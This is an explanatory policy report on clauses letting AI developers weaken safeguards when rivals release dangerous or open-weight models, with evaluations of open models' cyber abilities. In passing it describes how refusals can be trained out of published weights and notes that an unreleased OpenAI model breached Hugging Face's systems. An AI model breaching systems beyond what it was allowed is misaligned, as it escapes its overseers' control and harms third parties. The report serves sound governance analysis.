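# Non-signatory AI developers and open-weight releases as grounds for weakening safeguards

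## Safety frameworks and the developers outside them

Most of the largest AI companies publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and the protections it will apply once a model has them. Several also contain a competitor-conditional clause, which roughly means that the company may lower its protections if a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable ones. The rival might be a firm that never promised any protections, one that publishes its models for anyone to download, or both. Whether such a release is a good reason to relax protections depends a great deal on what they were achieving before it.

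Events in June 2026 came close to the case these clauses were written for. Anthropic's Mythos system had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits for them without human guidance. Anthropic then publicly released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. That same month, the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had a new model, GLM-5.2, available for anyone to download. Axios reported in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that GLM-5.2 matched models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work (carrying out long tasks with software tools) while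 officials in Washington were still debating how to release Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The parallel is inexact, because Opus 4.8 was not one of the models under debate and being good at agentic work is not the same as being good at writing exploits. But suppose the next downloadable model does match Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic would then be guarding an ability that any attacker could get by downloading that model and renting computers to run it. Would Anthropic's safeguards still do any good? If they did less good than before, should Anthropic be free to drop them?

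### From test to threshold to safeguards

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes a structure that the frameworks mostly share. A company identifies a few ways a model could do severe damage, usually by helping with biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks, or automating AI research. For each, it defines a capability threshold, the level of ability at which ordinary protections are no longer enough. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, from May 2025, set one such threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training (such as an undergraduate science degree) make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

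The company then tests its models against the threshold, typically before release but also during training and after release, and tries to draw out their full capabilities to avoid understating the danger. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to add stronger safeguards. These include security to protect the weights from theft and limits on what users can get from the model, such as refusals, automatic filters, monitoring and restricted access. If the company cannot put adequate safeguards in place, most frameworks call for it to withhold the release, and some call for it to stop development too. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has two levels. At "High", safeguards must be in place before deployment, and at "Critical", they must be in place during development.

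OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons depends on whether a model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. The threshold therefore already accounts for what exists outside OpenAI, but only as of that year. If OpenAI compared its models with the newest ones on the market instead, one careless release by another developer could make a dangerous model count as acceptable, even though the model had not changed.

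These frameworks may bind developers only loosely. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are perhaps unsurprising in a field this young. The more relevant finding is that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, which the researchers think could let standards slide collectively. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing competitors' actions. The frameworks also change quickly. METR's list of *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic moved from version 2.2 to 3.0 in February 2026 and has since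 reached 3.4.

### What publishing the weights does to each safeguard

A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers set during training, and anyone who has them has the model. A company that keeps its weights closed runs the model on computers it controls, so every request goes through the company. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (Chatham House, 2026) contrasts the closed models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which users can download and modify.

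A newly downloaded open-weight model still refuses the requests it was trained to refuse, because the effects of that training are stored in its weights. But refusal training mostly teaches a model when to decline and leaves its knowledge largely in place. Anyone with the weights can weaken or remove the refusals by training the model a little further on examples in which it complies, using a tiny fraction of the computing that the original training took.

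Filters are usually separate programs that scan requests and answers for content such as weapons instructions. A developer can publish its filter with the weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to switch it on, and an attacker will leave it off.

Developers cannot monitor use or ban accounts when people run downloaded copies of a model, because they do not see the traffic. Publishing a model's weights also ends access limits that reserve the strongest version for vetted organisations, and it removes the purpose of security controls against theft, since anyone can download the weights.

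Released weights also cannot be recalled. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 because users reached it through Anthropic, but no government order could have removed GLM-5.2 from the machines that already had it. If the developer later fixes a dangerous flaw, the fix reaches only the people who choose to install it, and those are not the people likely to misuse the model.

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and planned to release the full weights by 27 July, according to Scientific American. Before the release, people used K3 through Moonshot, which could in principle monitor them or cut off their access. Once the weights were out, other organisations could host and modify the model under whatever rules they liked. K3's size limits the danger somewhat, because running it takes several servers' worth of specialised chips. An attacker would have to rent the hardware or find a hosting company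 that does little to vet its customers, but neither is very hard.

Precautions that an open-weight developer takes before publishing a model can still limit misuse afterward. The developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that an attacker has less to uncover, although someone who has that material can train it back in. It can also test the model and withhold it if the results are bad. Nearly all of the model's safety therefore depends on the decision to release it, which the developer cannot reverse.

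### The Seoul commitments

The closest thing AI developers have to a shared promise is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. AGORA hosts the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models, set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how they would stay within those thresholds. "In the extreme", they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep the risk below the threshold. They also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

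Nothing in the text excuses a signatory because another developer is careless. The closest provision lets companies' approaches evolve with the science, provided that they explain the change publicly. A company could argue that its rivals' conduct is relevant under the passage on assessing risk, which mentions the context of development and deployment, but that would be a stretch.

The text is also compatible with open release. Its provision on protecting weights covers "unreleased" ones. A signatory may publish a model's weights if the remaining risk stays under the signatory's own threshold. Because few safeguards survive publication, that condition should restrict open models more than closed ones.

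Sixteen organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit. The UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions in February 2025, when the chip designer Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined, bringing the total to twenty. 01.AI specialises in open-source models (MLex, 2025).

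According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Two more, IBM and Samsung, had published something related that fell short of a framework. The other six had published neither: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, still found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu.

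### Non-signatory and open-weight are different things

Discussions of competitor-conditional clauses tend to run two properties together. A non-signatory developer is one that has made no public commitment of a given kind, here the Seoul commitments. An open-weight developer is one that publishes its models. DeepSeek happens to be both, and since it's the example everybody reaches for, the two have come to look like one. They come apart easily:

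| | Weights published | Weights closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Signed at Seoul or joined later** | Meta (Llama models), Mistral (Large 3), Zhipu (GLM-5.2) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (flagship models) |
| **Did not sign** | DeepSeek (V4), Moonshot AI (Kimi K3), Xiaomi (MiMo models), Alibaba (many Qwen models) | Alibaba (Qwen-3.7) |

Alibaba is in the table twice because, as the newsletter AI Under Heaven points out, it kept Qwen-3.7 closed after years of publishing Qwen weights. Openness should therefore be classified by model, since a company's reputation for it is a poor guide to any particular release.

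Signing predicts rather little about the quality of a developer's safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave an F for safety frameworks to both Mistral, which signed, and DeepSeek, which did not. They gave a D-minus to both Zhipu, a signatory, and Alibaba, a non-signatory. The index does not grade Moonshot or Xiaomi. These results are less surprising given that a signatory without a framework has not kept its main promise.

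Whether a model's weights are open is firmer evidence of which safeguards can still exist than whether its developer signed a safety framework. A closed model from a non-signatory may have good filters and monitoring or none at all, and outsiders would have to find out. If an open-weight model has a dangerous ability, anyone who downloads it can run it without filters or monitoring, even if its developer signed every framework. If a company relaxes its safeguards because attackers can already get the ability elsewhere, whether a rival signed a framework is almost irrelevant compared with whether attackers can get the ability from the rival's model.

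Open-weight developers can still take some precautions. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, listed a staged release for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and, in a later issue, curbs on cyber offence at Kimi. A staged release gives defenders and testers more time. Curbs on a hosted service apply only while people use that service, and curbs trained into published weights can be reversed like any other refusal.

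### What Chinese developers have promised at home

DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments, but they did sign a later Chinese pledge. In December 2024, seventeen companies signed the safety commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance. AGORA's translation of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu among them, as well as DeepSeek, under the garbled name "Beijing DeepQuest". Moonshot and Xiaomi did not sign the Seoul commitments and are not among the first signers of the Chinese ones.

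The signers pledged to set up safety teams, have specialists attack their models in tests before release, protect data and infrastructure, and be open about what their models can and cannot do. Unlike the Seoul text, the pledge directly addresses open release, committing companies to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", but it does not specify the measures. It also has no equivalent of the Seoul thresholds and no promise to withhold a model. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, thinks the pledge is similar enough to the Seoul text that it was probably inspired by it, and suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to a government trying to signal that it embraces AI. He also sees reason to take the pledge seriously, because the alliance works under the guidance of China's industry ministry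 and its earlier work laid the ground for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

China Media Project is more sceptical in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), calling the pledge a perfect example of "imagined convergence". Part of the problem is that the two sides test for different things. Concordia AI reported in *AI Safety in China #24* that foreign evaluations lean towards severe risks and malicious use, and Chinese ones towards compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. A Chinese company could meet the pledge by domestic standards without ever checking whether its model helps people build weapons.

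The alliance's work contributed to a second text in July 2025, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). It came from CnAISDA, a network of Chinese research institutions that represents the country abroad on AI safety. The framework added international cooperation and a promise to assess and prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios", but again set no threshold. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) wrote that DeepSeek was missing from the second round and that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. A reader commented under the article that the second text was a plan for later work which companies had not yet had the chance to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first. The point about Seoul is harder to dispute, since Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI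 signed both the Seoul and the Chinese commitments and all three are on METR's list of companies without a framework.

In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state think tank behind the pledge, published safety ratings for fifteen open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. All three companies had signed the pledge seven months earlier. The ChinAI newsletter's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that one model was rated controllable, three low risk and nine medium risk, which leaves two rated above medium. These were mid-2025 models, well behind GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and the academy has anonymised most of the results from its wider testing, so outsiders have little way to tell whose safeguards have improved since.

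## What the clauses say

The clearest competitor-conditional clause is section 4.3 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's safety framework. OpenAI introduced it with version 2 in April 2025. It applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a system that reaches OpenAI's High or Critical threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI research, without safeguards comparable to the ones OpenAI has committed to. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if:

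- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges that it is making the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The clause mentions adjusting safeguards but not lowering them. Its conditions make sense only for lowering them, though, because OpenAI doesn't need anyone's permission to add protections.

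### What would trigger OpenAI's clause

The trigger depends on whether the other developer's model has the dangerous ability and lacks safeguards, not on whether the developer signed the Seoul commitments or publishes its weights. A Seoul signatory running a careless closed service could meet the trigger, while a non-signatory with strong filters and monitoring would not. An open-weight model at the High threshold would meet it almost automatically, because few safeguards survive publication.

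A single careless developer is enough to trigger the clause, so the least careful developer could end up setting the level of safety for others. The clause limits any weakening to the same area of risk. If another company releases a model that helps novices make biological weapons, OpenAI can't use that release to loosen its protections against cyberattacks.

The framework is also broader than OpenAI's summary of it. Section 4.3 covers a developer that "might develop or release" a high-risk system. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the blog post announcing version 2, mentions only a developer that "releases" one, and the framework's change log has the same narrower wording. Under Section 4.3, a company that trained a dangerous model and never gave outsiders access to it could count. A plausible reason for including development is that a model that speeds up AI research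 can be dangerous even if only its maker uses it. But outsiders can test a released model, whereas they would usually know about an internal one only from leaks or the developer's own account.

### How much the three conditions protect

OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If OpenAI loosened its cyber filters and criminals used the model for a few hundred extra ransomware attacks on mid-sized companies, the risk of severe harm might not meaningfully increase, in which case section 4.3 would allow the change. OpenAI notes that its wider safety work also deals with smaller harms, so other policies might still prevent it. The framework gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase, and OpenAI makes the assessment itself.

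OpenAI would have to acknowledge publicly that it was making an adjustment, but it would not have to name the other developer, publish the evidence, or give advance notice. The clause also does not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the other developer later improves or withdraws its model.

The floor, which OpenAI says it included "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", depends on the other developer's safeguards. If those are decent but slightly weaker than OpenAI's, the floor limits how far OpenAI can cut its own. If the developer has published the weights of a model that is good at cyberattacks, almost no safeguards remain to compare with, and OpenAI could cut its protections to one weak filter and still be more protective. A stricter reading would also count what the developer did before publication, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, but those measures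 aren't always hard to exceed. The floor therefore constrains OpenAI least when the other model is open-weight, and the condition about overall risk is then almost the only limit.

The framework also leaves unclear which safeguards OpenAI could adjust. Section 4.4 counts security controls as safeguards, while other passages list the two separately. This matters most for AI that speeds up AI research, where security controls are the only protection the framework requires at the High threshold. If "safeguards" excludes them, OpenAI would have nothing to adjust there under section 4.3, but if it includes them, a rival's carelessness could justify weaker protection against theft.

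For High cyber models, the framework requires protections against misuse and, when OpenAI uses such a model widely inside the company, protections against the model misbehaving. A rival model that anyone can download might make the misuse protections less valuable, since attackers could use that model instead, but it doesn't make OpenAI's own agents safer to run inside the company. Section 4.3 doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of protection, although the condition about overall risk should account for the difference if OpenAI applies it carefully.

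The clause has a stranger effect at the Critical threshold, where Version 2 specifies no safeguards and commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified them. If a rival then built a Critical system and continued development, the protection that OpenAI could "adjust" would seem to be its own halt. OpenAI may not have intended this, as it had no Critical models when it wrote the framework and expected to update the text before it had one.

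### Who decides at OpenAI

Section 4.3 names no approver, so the framework's ordinary procedure presumably applies. Under that procedure, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, then makes the decision and can do so without the group's participation. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse a decision.

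The group may ask independent experts for their opinion, but it doesn't need any outsider's agreement. The people who would have to confirm that a rival was careless, and judge that weaker safeguards would do little harm, all work for the company or sit on its board, and the company stands to save money and time from weakening them.

### A quieter route in section 4.2

OpenAI could get a similar result without using section 4.3. Before OpenAI deploys a High model, the Safety Advisory Group has to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Under section 4.2 of OpenAI's framework, the group weighs the model's abilities and their risks, the safeguards and their effectiveness, and "the baseline risk from other deployments". To assess that baseline, it reviews other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of how those companies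 protect them.

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model at the High threshold for cyberattacks, and a skilled attacker can get past its filters with a few days' work. If no comparable model were available, the group might well ask for better filters. Now suppose anyone can download an equally capable model. Under section 4.3, OpenAI could keep its filters as they are only after confirming what the other model can do, announcing the change, and showing that its own protections were still stronger than the other model's. Under section 4.2, the group could treat the other model as part of the baseline and find the same filters sufficient. The written requirement would not have changed, so OpenAI would have no adjustment to announce.

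The section 4.2 route covers only models that other companies have deployed, not their internal systems. The baseline is one consideration among several, and nothing obliges the group to treat a high baseline as a reason for leniency. In principle, the group could conclude that releasing a second dangerous model is even less acceptable when one is already available. But the change log describes this part of the update as clarifying OpenAI's "focus on marginal risk, including the context of other systems available on the market", which suggests that OpenAI's own contribution is meant to look smaller when other systems on the market are more dangerous.

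OpenAI makes a general promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments and any other decisive context. If a decision depended on the baseline, an honest account should therefore mention it. But OpenAI may redact or summarise these disclosures, and it doesn't have to state plainly that it accepted weaker protections because of a competitor.

OpenAI's High thresholds for AI research and biological weapons both have fixed baselines, its own researchers in 2024 for the first and the tools of 2021 for the second. Only the judgement about safeguards uses a baseline that changes with what is on the market. So if another developer released a model carelessly, an OpenAI model would keep its High label, but the safeguards that go with it could be weakened.

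### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

Version 2 may soon be replaced. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI had just found that one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

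OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) was vaguer. In it, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. It gave no date or draft text, and it didn't mention marginal risk or what it would do about careless competitors. The changes it had already made all tightened control over its own models: stronger isolation for the computers that run model-written code, wider monitoring, and a two-week pause in part of its training. It is still unclear what will happen to section 4.3. OpenAI has less use for a clause about other developers' models when it is adding protections because its own have misbehaved, but it might still want to keep the option open.

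On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold. The post's link to the April 2025 framework suggests that version 2 was still in use and that OpenAI had not finished the update it expected to make before any model reached that threshold. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early October 2026, so as far as outsiders can tell, section 4.3 is still in force.

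In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to cover its duties under California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the new framework does not replace it.

The legal framework's rules on accepting risk contain no equivalent of section 4.3. If the risk remaining after safeguards is unacceptable, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has added enough protection to bring the risk down to an acceptable level. OpenAI can still consider other companies' models, because it lists "insights from other deployed models" among the sources for its risk assessments. The legal framework also covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. A cut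 in safeguards could therefore pass the test in section 4.3, which covers only harm to thousands of people or losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and still be too risky under the legal framework.

### Anthropic's old exception

Anthropic's framework has changed more than OpenAI's. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent, and Anthropic would have had to consult governments first.

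The exception became broader in version 2.0, in October 2024, and stayed through version 2.2. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a strict commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world, on the grounds that Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would be small.

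In return, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. OpenAI's section 4.3 doesn't require OpenAI to lobby for rules that would make the exception unnecessary. But Anthropic's footnote didn't require Anthropic to stay more protective than the careless developer, and it set no standard of proof comparable to OpenAI's "rigorously confirm". It also allowed Anthropic to act before the other developer had crossed the threshold.

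### How Anthropic turned the exception around

Version 3.0 replaced this arrangement in February 2026. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. The newest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now lists two sets of protections for each capability threshold. The first is the company's own plan, which Anthropic expects to carry out whatever other companies do. The second is a set of recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

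Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the full set of safeguards unless a careless rival gave Anthropic a reason to lower them. Having less than the full set is now closer to the default, because version 3.4 requires Anthropic to follow its own plan, though careful rivals can give it a reason to do more. An appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors", contains what Anthropic calls "competitor-contingent commitments", which are meant to keep it in line with the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following them too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

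Outsiders can't easily tell how good a company's safeguards are, so the evidence about a rival will be unclear in many cases. When it is, OpenAI can't confirm the trigger in its section 4.3, and its safeguards stay where they are. Under Anthropic's current policy, the same uncertainty means that Anthropic can't be confident in its rivals, so its promise to match the recommendations doesn't apply. Anthropic no longer has to prove that a competitor is careless before doing less than it thinks the whole industry should do.

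How much this matters depends on the gap between the plan and the recommendations, and the gap varies a lot:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** Anthropic plans to keep its existing "ASL-3" protections, which include filters, limits on who gets exemptions from them, rewards for people who find ways round them, and security controls. It promises equally strong or stronger measures over time and expects to meet its own recommendations, though it won't guarantee that against attackers who keep adapting.
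- **New kinds of chemical and biological weapons.** The recommendations call for protections that would stop even well-funded teams from misusing or stealing the model. Anthropic thinks this would probably mean security at around level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, which is meant to hold off most routine operations by the most capable state hackers. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, identify the most worrying routes to such weapons, and share policy proposals with governments.
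- **AI systems that might sabotage their developers or users.** Anthropic plans to describe its systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in regular public Risk Reports, and expects to meet the recommendations.
- **AI that can automate research.** The recommendations would have a developer show that neither top-tier states nor its own insiders, up to the CEO, could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's plan has ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and a Risk Report with at least one outside reviewer, but no promise to reach that standard alone.

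For known weapons, Anthropic has a better minimum standard than OpenAI. The minimum is Anthropic's own current level of protection, and even a very unsafe open-weight release from another developer wouldn't lower it. For the more dangerous abilities, the part of Anthropic's plan that doesn't depend on competitors is weaker than what Anthropic thinks the world needs. Some of that part is also less firm than it looks, because much of the plan comes from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as public goals that it will grade itself on and "not hard commitments".

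For the most dangerous abilities, the level of security Anthropic recommends depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Developers inside such a regime wouldn't need to guard their weights against each other. A developer that refuses all commitments is therefore a reason for stronger security in Anthropic's recommendations, while under OpenAI's section 4.3 it can be a reason for weaker safeguards. The two positions are less contradictory than they sound, because a reckless rival has more to gain from stealing a dangerous model before it has built its own.

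The competitor appendix dates from version 3.0. Anthropic keeps earlier versions of the policy on its website, with marked-up comparisons for most updates, so outsiders can at least see what changed.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Four other large developers published frameworks in February 2025, none with a clause as detailed as OpenAI's. All four let the state of the market affect their duties, though Amazon did so only to some extent.

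Google DeepMind's provision was the broadest. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* warned that some protections lose much of their value to society unless every relevant developer applies them. It recommended those protections to the industry as a whole and added that Google's own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The provision did not require Google to confirm that a trigger had been met, keep a minimum set of safeguards, or announce that it was withholding protections. Anthropic reached a similar position a year later, but it also listed what it would do regardless of other developers.

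Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* put the comparison with other models into its thresholds. A model reached the most serious level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario Meta had identified, such as a particular kind of biological attack. If an attacker could already carry out the scenario with someone else's model, Meta's model would not uniquely enable it, and Meta would have no reason under the framework to stop development. OpenAI's biological threshold avoids this by using 2021 as its baseline. A company using Meta's test never has to announce that it is lowering its safeguards, because the model doesn't reach the level at which they apply.

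Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* allowed something similar during model assessment. Its assessors could consider how much the model added to the tools and information already available, including open-weight models. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* had no clause that relaxed safeguards because of a competitor, but its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons depended on whether a model gave material help beyond other publicly available research or tools. If "tools" includes downloadable AI models, which would be a natural reading, a competitor's release could raise that threshold too.

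The table compares these provisions. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon describe the February 2025 texts.

| Provision | When other developers matter | What the company may then do | Conditions and floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, section 4.3 (April 2025) | One developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Adjust required safeguards in that area | Rigorous confirmation, no meaningful increase in severe risk, public acknowledgement; must stay more protective than the other developer |
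| OpenAI, section 4.2 (April 2025) | Others have deployed models past the thresholds | Count the baseline risk when judging whether safeguards suffice | General disclosure duties only; no floor tied to competitors |
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | One developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures and poses a serious risk | Lower required safeguards | Acknowledge overall risk and press the US government to regulate; no floor |
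| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Anthropic is not confident that the other relevant developers follow its recommendations | Do less than the industry-wide recommendations | Its own company plan, including protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for chemical and biological weapons |
| Google DeepMind | Others do not adopt similar protocols | Possibly not adopt some protocols itself | None stated |
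| Meta | Existing tools already enable the catastrophic scenario | Treat the model as below the most serious level | None tied to competitors |
| Microsoft | Comparable tools or open-weight models are available | Count only what the model adds | None tied to competitors |
| Amazon | Public research or tools already give the same help with weapons | Treat the model as below the threshold | No clause for relaxing safeguards above the threshold |

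## Confirming that an outside release meets the trigger

OpenAI's framework does not define what it would take to "rigorously confirm" the trigger in section 4.3. The closest guide is the procedure OpenAI uses to decide whether one of its own models has reached a threshold.

OpenAI begins with automated tests that stand in for the dangerous ability, and it sets in advance the score that would suggest a model may have reached the threshold. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available, because a determined attacker would also try to get the most out of the model. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, its testers should also fine-tune the model, training it further on relevant examples. The Safety Advisory Group can then ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or outside assessments. Even then, OpenAI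 treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what people might get out of the model in practice.

That caution makes sense for OpenAI's own models. When OpenAI can't tell whether one of them has crossed a threshold, assuming that it has leads at worst to some unnecessary protection. If it makes the same assumption about a competitor's model, it may weaken its protections in response to a danger that doesn't exist. Evidence that is good enough for adding safeguards can therefore be too weak for removing them, and OpenAI could consistently treat its own model as High without counting an equally capable outside model as confirmed.

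To meet the trigger, OpenAI would have to show that the outside model has the threshold ability and that its safeguards aren't comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. It is less clear whether OpenAI must also show that the release has made severe harm more likely, because section 4.3 says only that such a release "could" do so. But the case for relaxing safeguards depends on that increase in risk, because if the world is about as dangerous as it was before the release, OpenAI's safeguards are as useful as before.

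### Testing for the ability

Anyone with enough hardware can test a model whose weights are public. Testers can remove its refusals, fine-tune it, give it better tools and check one another's results. With a closed service, they can test only the version the developer serves, usually with refusals and filters on, so a low score may reflect a weak model or strong safeguards. If a model is only rumoured to exist, nobody outside the company can test it.

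The best public evidence therefore concerns open-weight models, and most of it is about cyberattacks. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, published its first comparison of open and closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks in areas such as exploiting vulnerabilities and cryptography. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, and eight normally require at least ten years of it. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

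AISI also tried the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about twenty machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out just under seven months earlier, while V4-Pro did worse than a second-tier model seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It warns that these results can't be used to draw conclusions about other abilities, or to predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

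The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, reached a similar view. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2's cyber ability is close to that of Opus 4.6, and its overall ability is close to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. CAISI combines many benchmarks into one score using a method from human testing. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore solves it half the time. The method ranks models by ability on a single scale, but it doesn't show where on that scale OpenAI's High threshold begins.

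Later that month the two institutes tested Kimi K3 together, before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. In this benchmark, a model is given a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and must build the most powerful exploit it can. The most powerful exploits achieve arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

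The research organisation Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a longer lag for cyber ability in October. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a figure from Lyptus Research.

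| Who measured | Open-weight model | What they tested | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 cyber tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability, 15 benchmarks | About 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Overall ability, several fields | About 8 months |
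| Epoch AI | Leading open models since January 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open models generally | 291 cyber tasks | 5.7 months |

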